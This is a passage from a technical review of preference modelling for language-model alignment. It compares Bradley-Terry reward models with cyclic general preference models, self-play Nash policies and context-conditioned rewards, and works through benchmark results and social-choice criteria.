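| Chawla and colleagues | Repeated samples from one model for each wording and order | Yes, for language models |
| Xu and colleagues | Preference probabilities from one model, in both orders | Yes, for language models |
| Jester and Sushi | Ratings or rankings | No |
| MT-Bench | Single votes by various people | Hardly |
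| HH-RLHF | One comparison of two responses per prompt | No |

Among the human data on chatbot answers, MT-Bench comes closest to testing for cycles with the judge and the conditions fixed. It has about 3,300 votes on six models' answers to 80 questions. That is fewer than three votes on average for each pair of answers, and those votes usually come from different people.

Some other data sets have the same limitation as Sushi. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses data from an experiment on group deliberation, in which participants in 2,710 groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. A group's majority preferences can form a cycle, but the data cannot show whether any participant's own preferences do, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

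None of the human feedback data sets in the table can therefore show whether people have stable cyclic preferences among a language model's responses. A suitable experiment would ask the same people to compare three responses to one prompt by one stated criterion, with each pair appearing at least twice in a session and again in later sessions. Memory would be a problem. Regenwetter and colleagues could hide repeated gambles among many similar ones, but a person who has read three essays will probably recognise them and may repeat an earlier choice to be consistent.

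## What experiments show about each approach

Stable cycles are hard to detect in existing human feedback data, so researchers have tested general preference models on cycles they constructed. They have also compared these models with Bradley-Terry on standard benchmarks and used them to train language models. Experiments on conditioning use different data, so the two approaches have no common set of scores.

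### Cycles built by switching the criterion

Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic data sets from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several responses each. A language model had rated every response for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. For each cycle, they looked for three responses to one prompt in which A was rated higher than B on one criterion, B higher than C on another, and C higher than A on a third. In their worked example, however, they use honesty for two of the three pairs. They labelled each pair using only the criterion for that pair. Each data set leaves out one of the four criteria and contains between 216 and 363 instances.

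A Bradley-Terry model and GPM were trained on each set, both starting from the same small language model, Gemma-2B. The table gives the share of pairs on which each model picked the labelled winner.

| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
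| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A scalar reward can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so Bradley-Terry can score at most 66.7%. A random ranking would average 50%. On three of the four sets, the Bradley-Terry model scored closer to 66.7% than to 50%, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as guessing at random.

The cycle exists because the researchers chose a different criterion for each pair, so the labels don't require a cyclic model. A reward model that received the criterion as an input could reproduce every label by giving each response its rating on that criterion. A fixed mix of criteria could not, because each preference in the cycle is certain and the three probabilities add up to 3, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 2. GPM's perfect score shows that its embeddings can represent a cycle, which the theory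 already implied, but it isn't evidence that people have cyclic preferences.

It is also unclear how well GPM would predict cycles it had not seen. Zhang and colleagues say that they tested "on the training dataset but with different comparison pairs", which leaves the split ambiguous. If they had trained on two links of each cycle and tested on the third, a Bradley-Terry model that had learned to prefer A to B and B to C would wrongly prefer A to C, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The Bradley-Terry model actually scored 50% to 63%, so that split is unlikely. With 50 passes through a few hundred examples, GPM could easily have memorised most of the links.

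Zhang and colleagues also present two examples from UltraFeedback as cycles that occur without a change of criterion. In one, three responses (A, B and C) describe an arts centre in Mississippi. Zhang and colleagues suggest that A beats B because it is more accurate, that some evaluators would prefer B to C because C describes a different institution, and that others would prefer C to A because C is more thorough. If these preferences come from different evaluators, this is an aggregate cycle. The ratings don't form a cycle, since their totals over the four criteria are 17 for C, 14 for A and 13 for B. In the other example, A must beat B for there to be a cycle, but B is rated higher on three of the four criteria.

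Huang and colleagues used a similar construction to test whether a model can learn a cycle and a dominant response together. They added a fourth response with higher ratings than the other three, giving six pairs per prompt. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, and later towards 100%. A model that always picks the dominant response and guesses within the cycle gets an average of 4.5 of the six pairs right, or 75%, so the models learned the ranking before the cycle. GPM with a single plane never learned the cycle, as its geometry implies. HRC learned the ranking faster than a two-plane GPM and was more accurate at the end. Because these labels also came from switching criteria, the results support HRC over GPM but don't show that either is better than a reward model that knows the criterion.

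### Scores on reward-model benchmarks

RewardBench measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry and GPM on about 80,000 comparisons and reported a large advantage for GPM with Gemma-2B. Huang and colleagues later retrained both models on data from the same collection. The table shows the average accuracy, using the best size of GPM in each case.

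| Base model | Experiment | Bradley-Terry | GPM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85% | 82.29% | 7.44 |
| Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76% | 80.99% | 1.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56% | 91.90% | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46% | 91.14% | 0.68 |

With Gemma-2B, most of GPM's advantage disappeared in the repeat because the Bradley-Terry model did better. Its score on the chat questions rose from 67% to 82%, while that of a one-plane GPM hardly changed, going from 80.3% to 81.0%. One possible reason is how the scores were scaled. Huang and colleagues divided the scores of all their models by 0.1 before applying the logistic function. Zhang and colleagues did this for GPM, but the Bradley-Terry loss they give for their cyclic experiments has no such division. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies reward differences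 by ten, which can affect how quickly a model learns.

Little of GPM's remaining lead on RewardBench comes from predicting cycles. The benchmark compares only two responses to each prompt, so a scalar reward could in principle rank every pair correctly.

The same is true of RewardBench 2, which Huang and colleagues used for their main comparison, even though it has more than two responses per prompt. In most of its domains, a model must score the correct response above three incorrect ones. In a sixth domain, Ties, prompts have several correct answers, and the model must separate these from the incorrect ones without exaggerating the differences among the correct ones.

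| Model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM, one plane | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| GPM, two planes | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| HRC, one plane | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| HRC, two planes | 57.12% | 70.67% |

GPM beat Bradley-Terry in one of the four comparisons, while HRC beat Bradley-Terry in all four, by between 0.6 and 1.7 points. HRC's consistency is encouraging, but the differences are small and the table has no error bars. Huang and colleagues emphasise the Ties domain, where HRC scored 74.51% with Llama-3.1-8B and no other model scored above 73.53%. All the Ties scores they report are multiples of 1/102, so HRC's lead there is one item out of 102.

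### Whether the gains come from cycles

A model with a cyclic term could do better on data without cycles for several reasons. The cyclic term might fit inconsistent training labels, leaving a less noisy ranking. The extra outputs might make the model easier to train, or the scale gate might help it adjust its confidence to the prompt.

If representing complicated cycles were important, adding planes should help. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-2B, replacing a scalar reward with one plane raised the RewardBench average by 5.5 points. A second plane added 0.1 points and a third added another 1.9, but a fourth lowered the score by 1.3. With Llama-3.1-8B, the first plane accounted for 0.8 points of the total gain of 1.3. These results don't rule out an effect of cycles, because one plane can represent simple ones, but most of the improvement came from changing the form of the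 model and little from its capacity for more complicated preferences.

Minor design choices had effects of about the same size. With Llama-3.1-8B and two planes, for example, letting the embeddings vary in length lowered GPM's score from 91.60% to 90.18%, below the Bradley-Terry model's 90.56%. Three of the 16 versions of GPM that Zhang and colleagues trained from Llama-3.1-8B scored lower than Bradley-Terry.

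Huang and colleagues tested HRC with three features removed one at a time: the scale gate, the limits on its reward, and the fixed length of its embeddings. They ran each test with two sizes of HRC and two base models, which gave twelve comparisons. The score fell in nine, by up to 1.14 points, and rose in the other three, by up to 0.58.

None of these tests isolates the cyclic term. A better control would keep the same number of outputs but combine them into a single reward, for instance with a small network. If this model matched HRC, the gain would come from the extra outputs. If HRC still did better, the antisymmetric form would be a more likely explanation. The control could also have its own gate that rescales the reward for each prompt, since this can change the model's confidence without creating cycles.

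### Using the models to train a language model

Researchers can also judge a preference model by the language model it helps to train. Zhang and colleagues used Bradley-Terry and GPM to train Llama-3-8B with SPPO and their own variant, General Preference Optimization (GPO). GPO uses a response's average log-odds of winning, whereas SPPO uses its average win rate.

This changes the target slightly because near-certain wins count for more. In the cycle with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the Nash policy's shares of A, B and C change from 33%, 50% and 17% to 32%, 53% and 15%.

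The researchers evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the benchmark also includes a length-controlled win rate. The table shows the results after three rounds of SPPO, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

| Preference model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
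|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2B | 42.12% | 40.01% | 2,136 |
| GPM, 2B | 45.61% | 36.06% | 2,498 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 40.92% | 42.55% | 1,948 |
| GPM, 8B | 41.64% | 39.45% | 2,385 |

GPM had a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled one, and its answers were 17% to 22% longer. The twelve comparisons with this judge covered both training methods, both sizes of preference model and all three rounds. GPM had the higher raw win rate in all twelve, but the higher length-controlled win rate in only two.

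Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may better recognise the value of comprehensive answers, which the length correction penalises. But GPM may also have learned a stronger preference for length itself. The results don't show which explanation is right, although one setting shows clear signs of over-optimisation. After three rounds of GPO with the 8B version of GPM, the answers were 65% longer than with Bradley-Terry. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations marked out of 10, fell from 8.03 before training to 7.54 with GPM, but rose to 8.26 with Bradley-Terry.

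When Zhang and colleagues changed GPO to account for length, the two preference models performed almost identically. After one round, the length-controlled win rate was 45.55% with GPM and 45.51% with Bradley-Terry. These win rates come from a different judge than the one used in the table.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPM did not have this disadvantage. They trained another 8B Llama model with SPPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates after three rounds. The last column is for DSPPO, their version of self-play, which changes the weights of HRC's reward and cyclic terms between rounds.

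| Base of the preference model | Bradley-Terry, SPPO | GPM, SPPO | HRC, SPPO | HRC, DSPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 40.08% | 40.25% | 43.00% | 44.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.56% | 41.14% | 40.62% | 41.90% |

With the smaller preference model, HRC raised the win rate by about three points over Bradley-Terry under the same training method. With the larger one, the difference was only 0.06 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, HRC with SPPO beat Bradley-Terry by 2.7 points with the smaller preference model and 0.9 with the larger. A stronger base model may make the choice of preference model less important, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

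Huang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against one human annotator and two other judge models. The annotator agreed with it on 442 of 500 pairs of answers, and the other models ranked the three methods in the same order. These checks make it less likely that the ranking is peculiar to one judge, but they don't show how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

They also trained Gemma-2-9B using the preference models based on Gemma-2B. The length-controlled win rate was 48.79% with Bradley-Terry and SPPO, and 52.20% with HRC and DSPPO. Since both the preference model and the training method differ, this comparison can't show which was responsible for the higher win rate.

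### More ranking and less cycle

The details of DSPPO make it doubtful that the cyclic term caused the improvement. In round t, the method uses the score

(1 + λ/√t) × (reward term) + (1 − λ/√t) × (cyclic term).

Huang and colleagues set λ to 1 for their main results. The cyclic term has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the weight of the reward term falls from 2 to 1.58. Training stops after three rounds, so the language model never trains on the preferences as HRC learned them, with both weights equal to 1.

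Huang and colleagues varied λ using the preference model based on Llama-3.1-8B. The length-controlled win rate was 40.62% at λ = 0, which is ordinary SPPO. It rose to 41.90% at λ = 1 and fell to 38.66% at λ = −1, where the reward term has no weight in the first round and the cyclic term has double weight. They conclude that a model should learn the ranking before the cycles. The results are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that training works better when the cyclic term has less influence.

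Training on HRC's reward term alone, with the cyclic weight at zero throughout, would help decide between these explanations. The strength of the reward term should stay the same in both runs, because doubling it makes the preference probabilities more extreme and can change the result by itself.

### What self-play has shown

Self-play can also improve a language model when the preferences contain no cycles. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, three rounds of SPPO with the smaller Bradley-Terry model, which cannot represent cycles, raised the length-controlled win rate from 23% to 40%. Self-play with that model was in effect another way of maximising a reward. With the same judge, replacing Bradley-Terry with GPM usually lowered the length-controlled win rate and never changed it by more than 4.5 points.

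Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval are also poorly suited to testing a Nash policy, because the opponent never changes. In the cycle with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, suppose the benchmark's reference answer is always A. A policy that always produces C wins 80% of the time, while the Nash policy wins 50%. But the policy that always produces C would lose 70% of the time to an opponent that produced B. To test the Nash guarantee, researchers would have to look for the opponent that does best against each policy, for example by training new models to beat that policy.

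Before these experiments on language models, Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with repeated reward modelling on simulated control tasks. When a single reward explained the preferences, SPO needed less data. When some of the preferences were randomly reversed, the two methods performed about equally well. SPO also learned from preferences that depended on a whole sequence of behaviour, such as a preference for attempts that earned a high reward over the first three-quarters and stayed within a reward limit in the last quarter.

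Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on intransitive preferences by combining several simulated groups of judges whose pooled preferences formed a cycle. SPO consistently found a minimax winner, whereas the reward-based method always settled on a single behaviour. This is good evidence that self-play can find a randomised solution where a reward model cannot. But the cycle came from pooling the groups, and the comparison did not include a method that was given the group behind each judgement.

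Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) have since applied self-play to image generation. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, they train two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, with a method called Diff.-NPO. In each round, the current model generates pairs of images, a preference model picks the better image in each pair, and training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods that learn from preferences.

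They also say that the method avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption, which is only partly true. For images x and x′, where x is the winner, the loss has the form

−log σ( β( f(x) − f(x′) ) ),

where β is a constant and f(x) is the log-probability of x under the new model minus a weighted average of its log-probabilities under the original model and the previous round's model. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with βf as the reward. Within one round, the best fit ranks images by how often they beat images from the previous round's model. A cycle can affect training only because the opponent changes from one round to the next.

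Training on new images may also explain part of the improvement. Hu and colleagues' Diff.-NPO collects comparisons of the model's latest output, whereas Diffusion-DPO, the standard method they contrast it with, learns from a fixed set. A fair test of the Nash objective would give a reward-based method the same number of new images and comparisons in each round.

### Preferences that reverse with the context

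Experiments on conditioning test whether a reward model uses the context it receives. Pitis and colleagues created the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) data sets for this purpose. Each item has a prompt, two responses and two contexts, and the better response in one context is the worse one in the other. Each context is either a one-sentence criterion or a scenario describing the situation that led to the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and human validators agreed with its labels on 97% of a sample of criteria and 95% of a sample of scenarios.

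The researchers fine-tuned a 7B Mistral reward model on about 34,000 examples from the RPR training data and UltraFeedback. The table shows how often different models picked the labelled response when given the context. Multifaceted Bench, which uses system prompts as context, was not part of the training data.

| Model | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model before fine-tuning | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
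| The same model after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Without the context, every model necessarily scored close to 50% on the RPR data, because each response wins in one of the two contexts. A cyclic preference model would do no better without the context, since there are only two responses and the pooled preference between them is even.

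The RPR results therefore complement those on GPM's cyclic data sets, though each experiment's design guarantees an advantage for the method it was meant to demonstrate. On the RPR data, a model needs the context and gains nothing from a cyclic term. A model without the context does need a cyclic term on GPM's data sets, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested a scalar reward model that was given the criterion.

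A model that is highly accurate on realistic contexts can still fail to follow others. Pitis and colleagues also instructed models to give higher ratings to bad responses. A model that followed this instruction would usually disagree with the original labels. On Preference Bench, a set of comparisons with clear winners, the fine-tuned model still agreed with the original labels 29% of the time, and the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model agreed 87% of the time. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, the fine-tuned model agreed 52% of the time, so it mostly lost its original preference without reversing it.

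### Context for real votes

The Chatbot Arena votes are a harder test because the voters' actual contexts are unknown. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest a context for each of 1,000 votes after reading the prompt and both answers. Adding this context raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the voter had preferred, accuracy rose to 90.9%.

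The difference between 78.1% and 90.9% shows how much the source of the context matters. A context written after seeing the vote can reveal the winner, even if it reads like a general description of what the user wanted, so it can't show that conditioning would help with new votes. The gain of 0.9 points is a fairer estimate of the benefit when a model guesses the context without any information about the user, but it is too small to be conclusive on 1,000 votes.

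Contexts that apply to many choices are more promising. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the RPR test set as each user would. They then inferred new profiles from a few labelled choices and gave these profiles to the fine-tuned model.

| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
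| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| Original profile | 80.3% |

Pitis and colleagues found that, on average, as few as 16 choices could provide most of the original profile's benefit, but results varied widely between users. With 32 choices, accuracy rose from 31% to 76% for one profile but only from 53% to 61% for another.

Unlike the contexts that GPT-4 wrote after seeing a vote, these profiles were tested on choices for other prompts. But they came from simulated users who followed a written description. Real people may be less consistent, and a short profile may not capture what drives their choices. Since the same company's model wrote the profiles, labelled the choices and inferred the new profiles, accuracy with real users could be considerably lower.

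### Comparing the two approaches on the same data

A direct comparison would train a scalar reward model and HRC on the same votes, each with and without the context. The table shows the lowest average loss each of these four models could achieve on two populations. The first consists of the three groups of Bradley-Terry judges with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The second consists of identical judges who follow each link of the cycle two times in three.

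| Model | Three transitive groups | Identical judges with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward, no context | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| HRC, no context | 0.692 | 0.637 |
| Scalar reward with context | 0.510 | 0.693 |
| HRC with context | 0.510 | 0.637 |

Real data may contain both kinds of judge, so the most informative comparison is between HRC and the scalar reward when both receive the context. If HRC still predicts new votes better, some preferences remain that a scalar reward cannot represent even with the recorded context. Comparing the scalar reward with and without the context shows how much the context helps. Comparing HRC without the context to the scalar reward with it would mix up these two effects.

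Researchers would need at least three responses to each prompt, with votes on every pair, and should assign judges and criteria to pairs at random. They should also include a scalar model with as many outputs as HRC, to check whether extra capacity explains the difference.

Testing a model on new votes about the same responses would show whether a cycle is real or the model has fitted chance patterns. Testing it on votes about new prompts would show whether it has learned anything general about when cycles occur. A criterion such as honesty has a similar meaning from one prompt to the next, so a conditional model has an obvious basis for generalising. It is much less clear how HRC could predict that three new responses form a cycle, or in which direction.

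The number of new votes needed to measure the difference in average loss between the models depends on the strength of the cycles. If every link had a probability of 2/3 and the models had learned the probabilities exactly, the difference would equal two standard errors after about 130 votes. If every link had a probability of 0.55, this would take about 1,600 votes. Training the models would take many more.

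Researchers could run an inexpensive pilot with UltraFeedback's ratings by adding the criterion to each prompt in the existing cyclic data sets and training a scalar reward model on them. The model's accuracy should rise from around 60% to nearly 100%. This would confirm that the criterion explains those cycles, but ratings could not reveal cycles within a single context.

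## What a system should output when preferences form a cycle

Even a preference model that predicts every vote correctly does not determine which answer a user should receive. In the compound-interest example, a developer who knew all three groups' preferences could give each group its favourite response, give everyone the same one, or choose at random.

### What users receive from each policy

Suppose again that the three groups are equally common, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for each user's first, second and last choices. A context-aware policy, which receives the user's group as an input, gives hurried users the formula (A), learners the worked example (B) and trained users the derivation (C), so every user gets a utility of 2. Giving everyone the same response yields an average utility of 1, and so does the Nash policy for the pooled preferences, which produces each response a third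 of the time.

The context-aware policy also wins most direct comparisons with the Nash policy. Without noise, each user always picks the response with the higher utility. The Nash policy produces the user's favourite by chance a third of the time, which is a tie, and loses otherwise. If a tie counts as half a win, the context-aware policy wins 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 of the time. If users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, it still wins about 70% of the time.

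By definition, no rival policy beats a Nash policy more than half the time, but this holds only for rivals with the same information. If both players received the user's group, the Nash policy would give each group its favourite response, because that response beats the others within the group. The context-aware policy and the pooled Nash policy produce A, B and C equally often across the population, so the context-aware policy does better only because it matches the responses to the people who want them.

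### When the system has to guess the group

A real system may have to infer the group from the prompt or from earlier conversations. Suppose it guesses correctly with probability q, and its errors fall equally on the other two groups. A correct guess gives the user 2. A wrong guess gives them their second or last choice with equal probability, which is worth 0.5 on average. The overall average is

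2q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 1.5q.

This exceeds 1 whenever q is above 1/3, the accuracy of a random guess. Any guess better than chance therefore gives users higher average utility than the Nash policy. The win rate against the Nash policy, again ignoring noise, is 1/3 + q/2, which also exceeds one half whenever q is above 1/3. With 60% accuracy, the average utility is 1.4 and the win rate is 63%.

The threshold depends on which mistakes the system makes. A hurried user gets their second choice if the system mistakes them for a learner, but their last choice if it mistakes them for a trained user. If every mistake led to the user's last choice, the average would be 2q, so the system would need to be right more than half the time. If every mistake led to the second choice, the average would be 1 + q, so guessing could never do worse than the Nash policy.

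An average can also hide mistakes that repeatedly affect the same people. A system that misreads someone's profile may give them their last choice in every conversation, whereas the Nash policy would produce their favourite a third of the time. Asking the user what kind of explanation they want would often solve this. The system could also show several responses and let the user choose, which Halpern and colleagues mention as one way to serve a divided population.

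### When a Nash policy makes more sense

Sometimes the system cannot adapt to the user. A textbook gives every reader the same explanation, and an anonymous user's short prompt may give no hint of which group they belong to. Some users would rather keep the relevant information private. If the judges are identical and their preferences still form a cycle, knowing who is asking does not help, and there is no scalar utility to maximise.

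When context is missing in the three-group example, the Nash policy spreads the losses but does not raise average utility. If the system always produces A, learners get 0 every time, while the Nash policy gives every user an average of 1. This advantage is smaller for the textbook, because the random choice happens only once and one group still gets its last choice.

A more general argument for Nash policies concerns the worst case. Halpern and colleagues describe results by Gölz and colleagues on the ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy in question. A policy's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations that could have produced the same pooled preferences. The results assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with utility differences multiplied by a constant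 η. When η is large, the Nash policy's distortion is at most about η/2, and no method that receives one anonymous comparison from each annotator can guarantee less. Always producing the response with the highest Bradley-Terry reward can have a distortion of about η or more.

Here too, the comparison is only with policies that treat all users alike. In the three-group example, no such policy has an average utility above 1, so the Nash policy counts as optimal even though a context-aware policy would double everyone's average utility.

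### What majority rule requires

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, offers several criteria for the output. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by a majority. One criterion, Condorcet consistency, requires a method to select such a response whenever one exists. Nash policies meet this criterion, but reward training may not.

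For example, suppose 60% of judges are hurried, 40% are learners and none are trained. With fixed rankings, the formula, A, wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other responses, so a Nash policy always produces it. The worked example, B, wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C. Its average win rate of 70% is higher than A's 60%, so a Bradley-Terry reward ranks B first.

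Whether this is a mistake is debatable. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, B has an average utility of 1.4 and A only 1.2, because A is the last choice of 40% of users. Halpern and colleagues note that ranking by average win rate (Borda count) favours broadly acceptable responses, and that critics object that it favours bland ones. Choosing a Condorcet winner, however, can override a strong minority preference, as with the response that omits the grant for low-income students in the college-admissions example.

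When there is no Condorcet winner, the Smith set replaces it. This is the smallest set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set. If A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat a blank answer, the Smith set is A, B and C. A Smith-consistent method only outputs responses from the Smith set.

Nash policies are Smith consistent if no two responses tie. A Nash policy for the game restricted to A, B and C wins at least half the time against each of them and more than half the time against a blank answer. It would therefore beat any policy that sometimes produced a blank answer, so no Nash policy for the full game ever produces one.

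Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, examine which payoffs preserve this property. Instead of using the win probability t itself, a developer could use some function Ψ(t). If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the game is Smith consistent exactly when

- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2, and
- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

Both the win probability and its log-odds satisfy these conditions. Replacing one with the other can change how often the policy produces each member of a cycle, but it cannot make the policy produce a response outside the Smith set.

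The same reasoning applies to errors in a preference model. If the model gets every majority right, the Nash policy finds any Condorcet winner, even if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate. Smith consistency also requires the probabilities for A over B and B over A to add up to 1. Models with skew-symmetric embeddings guarantee this, but Shi and colleagues point out that several other preference models in use do not.

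Halpern and colleagues report that adding a near-copy of a response can change a Nash policy, however close the copy is. If 50.1% of judges prefer a rewording of B to the original, and the two do equally well against A and C, the rewording would receive all of B's probability. Users would hardly notice that change, but it makes the exact probabilities hard to interpret.

### A defence of scalar rewards

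Reward training works well in practice despite failing such basic criteria, and Xiao and colleagues explain this by how developers collect data. They assume that exactly one person judges each pair of responses, so every recorded preference probability is either 0 or 1. A response's average win rate then depends only on how many other responses it beat. A response that beat all the others, the Condorcet winner of the recorded votes, must therefore have the highest reward. If the votes form a complete ranking, reward training recovers that too.

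However, the recorded votes can differ from the population's preferences. Suppose a different judge, drawn at random from the population of 60% hurried judges and 40% learners, compares each pair. A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B wins both its comparisons with probability 40%, because everyone prefers it to C. The other 24% of the time, the three votes form a cycle. B is therefore more likely than A to be the recorded winner, although a majority of the population prefers A.

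The theorem also allows the reward of each response to take any value. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it can effectively pool single votes from many similar prompts. Its rewards may then move back towards the average win rates in the population.

Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour of reward training "largely incidental", since it results from the cost of hiring more labellers. They suggest training on a single label, the majority's choice, when several people judge each pair. The reward then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example above, this rule would put A first. But it treats a majority of 51% the same as one of 99%, and it cannot resolve the three-group cycle, where each response wins one contest.

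A reward model's features can also prevent it from following the majority. Nasipuri and colleagues study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. If three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 on the only feature, a linear reward cannot rank the middle one first. Ge and colleagues showed earlier that a linear reward trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can even rank a response below one that every judge considers worse.

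Nasipuri and colleagues add an adjustable correction, or slack, to the reward of each response. They then use linear programming to find the smallest total slack that makes the rewards agree with every unanimous preference and every majority preference. When the majority preferences form a cycle, the method discards enough of them to break it but keeps every unanimous preference. The resulting reward ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one.

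In the three-group cycle, the result depends on which majority the system discards. Discarding the preference for C over A puts A first, while discarding the preference for A over B puts B first. The majorities are equally large, so the pooled votes give no basis for choosing which to discard.

The slack applies only to responses in the training data, so a deployed model can use only the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also propose a version that penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong. On the group-deliberation rankings, this version violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry reward did.

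### Whether the output should mirror the population

If three people in five prefer one response and two prefer another, a Nash policy always produces the majority's choice, so the minority never gets the response it prefers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it would be fairer to produce the two responses 60% and 40% of the time, an aim they call preference matching.

Changing the game's payoff is not a general way to reach a target policy. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff that is a smooth, learnable function of the pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique Nash equilibrium matching that policy, even when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

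When preferences form a cycle, Xiao and colleagues propose dividing the population into groups whose preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model, finding the distribution that matches each group's preferences, and averaging these distributions, weighted by group size. A simple approximation is to produce each response as often as people rank it first, which is like picking a random person and producing their favourite.

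The table compares these policies, without accounting for noise, when 40% of users are hurried, 35% are learners and 25% are trained. The last column gives each policy's lowest win rate against any rival that isn't given the user's group as input.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average utility | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley-Terry reward | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.10 | 35% |
| Best worst-case single response | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.05 | 40% |
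| Nash policy | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Share of first choices | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.02 | 47% |
| Context-aware policy | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2.00 | 80% |

The Nash policy has the lowest average utility, which is the tradeoff for its guarantee. It also produces C more often than B, although more people have B as their favourite.

Producing responses in proportion to first choices gives the same overall frequencies as the context-aware policy, but only about half the average utility. Similarly, when users split 60–40 between two responses, sampling this way gives 52% of them the response they prefer, compared with 60% if the system always follows the majority and 100% if each response is matched to the user's preference. Proportional sampling may still be worthwhile if variety is valuable in itself, as Halpern and colleagues suggest it is in creative work.

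### Objections to random answers

Random answers can be inconsistent, as Pásztor and colleagues object. Someone who asks about compound interest twice might get a formula the first time and a derivation the second. On a more serious matter, two people in the same situation might get different advice for no reason anyone could give them.

A developer could meet the first complaint by making the random choice once for each user and keeping to it. Each person would get consistent answers, and the population as a whole would still get the Nash proportions. But some users would be permanently left with the option they like least, and similar people would still be treated unequally.

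In Pásztor and colleagues' sequential game, the Leader produces the single response with the best worst case, which is A in the table. This answer is predictable and has a slightly higher average utility than the Nash policy, but a rival that always produced C would beat it 60% of the time.

Pásztor and colleagues also calculate how much the Follower, which revises the Leader's response, helps users who ask for another response. With three equally common groups, two independent draws from the Nash policy include a given user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. Using a Leader and a Follower raises these figures to 67% and 100%. The improvement comes from not repeating a response, so a system that chose at random among the responses it had not yet shown would do just as well.

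In experiments by Pásztor and colleagues with a small language model, the Leader's answers won 50.3% of comparisons against those of a model trained with Nash-MD, as judged by the preference model. The Follower's revision beat the Leader's answer 60.5% of the time. When the Nash-trained model revised its own answers, the revision won 49.3% of the time, so training a model to revise seems to help. These results do not show that the Follower moved around a cycle, because a revision can also win by being better overall.

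In a larger model, revision raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lowered accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check. The Follower had a length-controlled win rate of 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 35.0% for the Leader. Its accuracy on IFEval was 61.9%, compared with 71.7% for the Leader.

### Who decides which contexts count

Conditioning on context faces a different objection, because whoever chooses the contexts also chooses whose preferences the system can satisfy. Suppose the three groups are equally common, but the developer records only one fact about each user. The system then gives all users with the same recorded value the response with the highest average utility across those users.

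| What the developer records | Hurried users get | Learners get | Trained users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the user is in a hurry | A (utility 2) | C (utility 1) | C (utility 2) |
| Whether the user is a learner | A (utility 2) | B (utility 2) | A (utility 1) |
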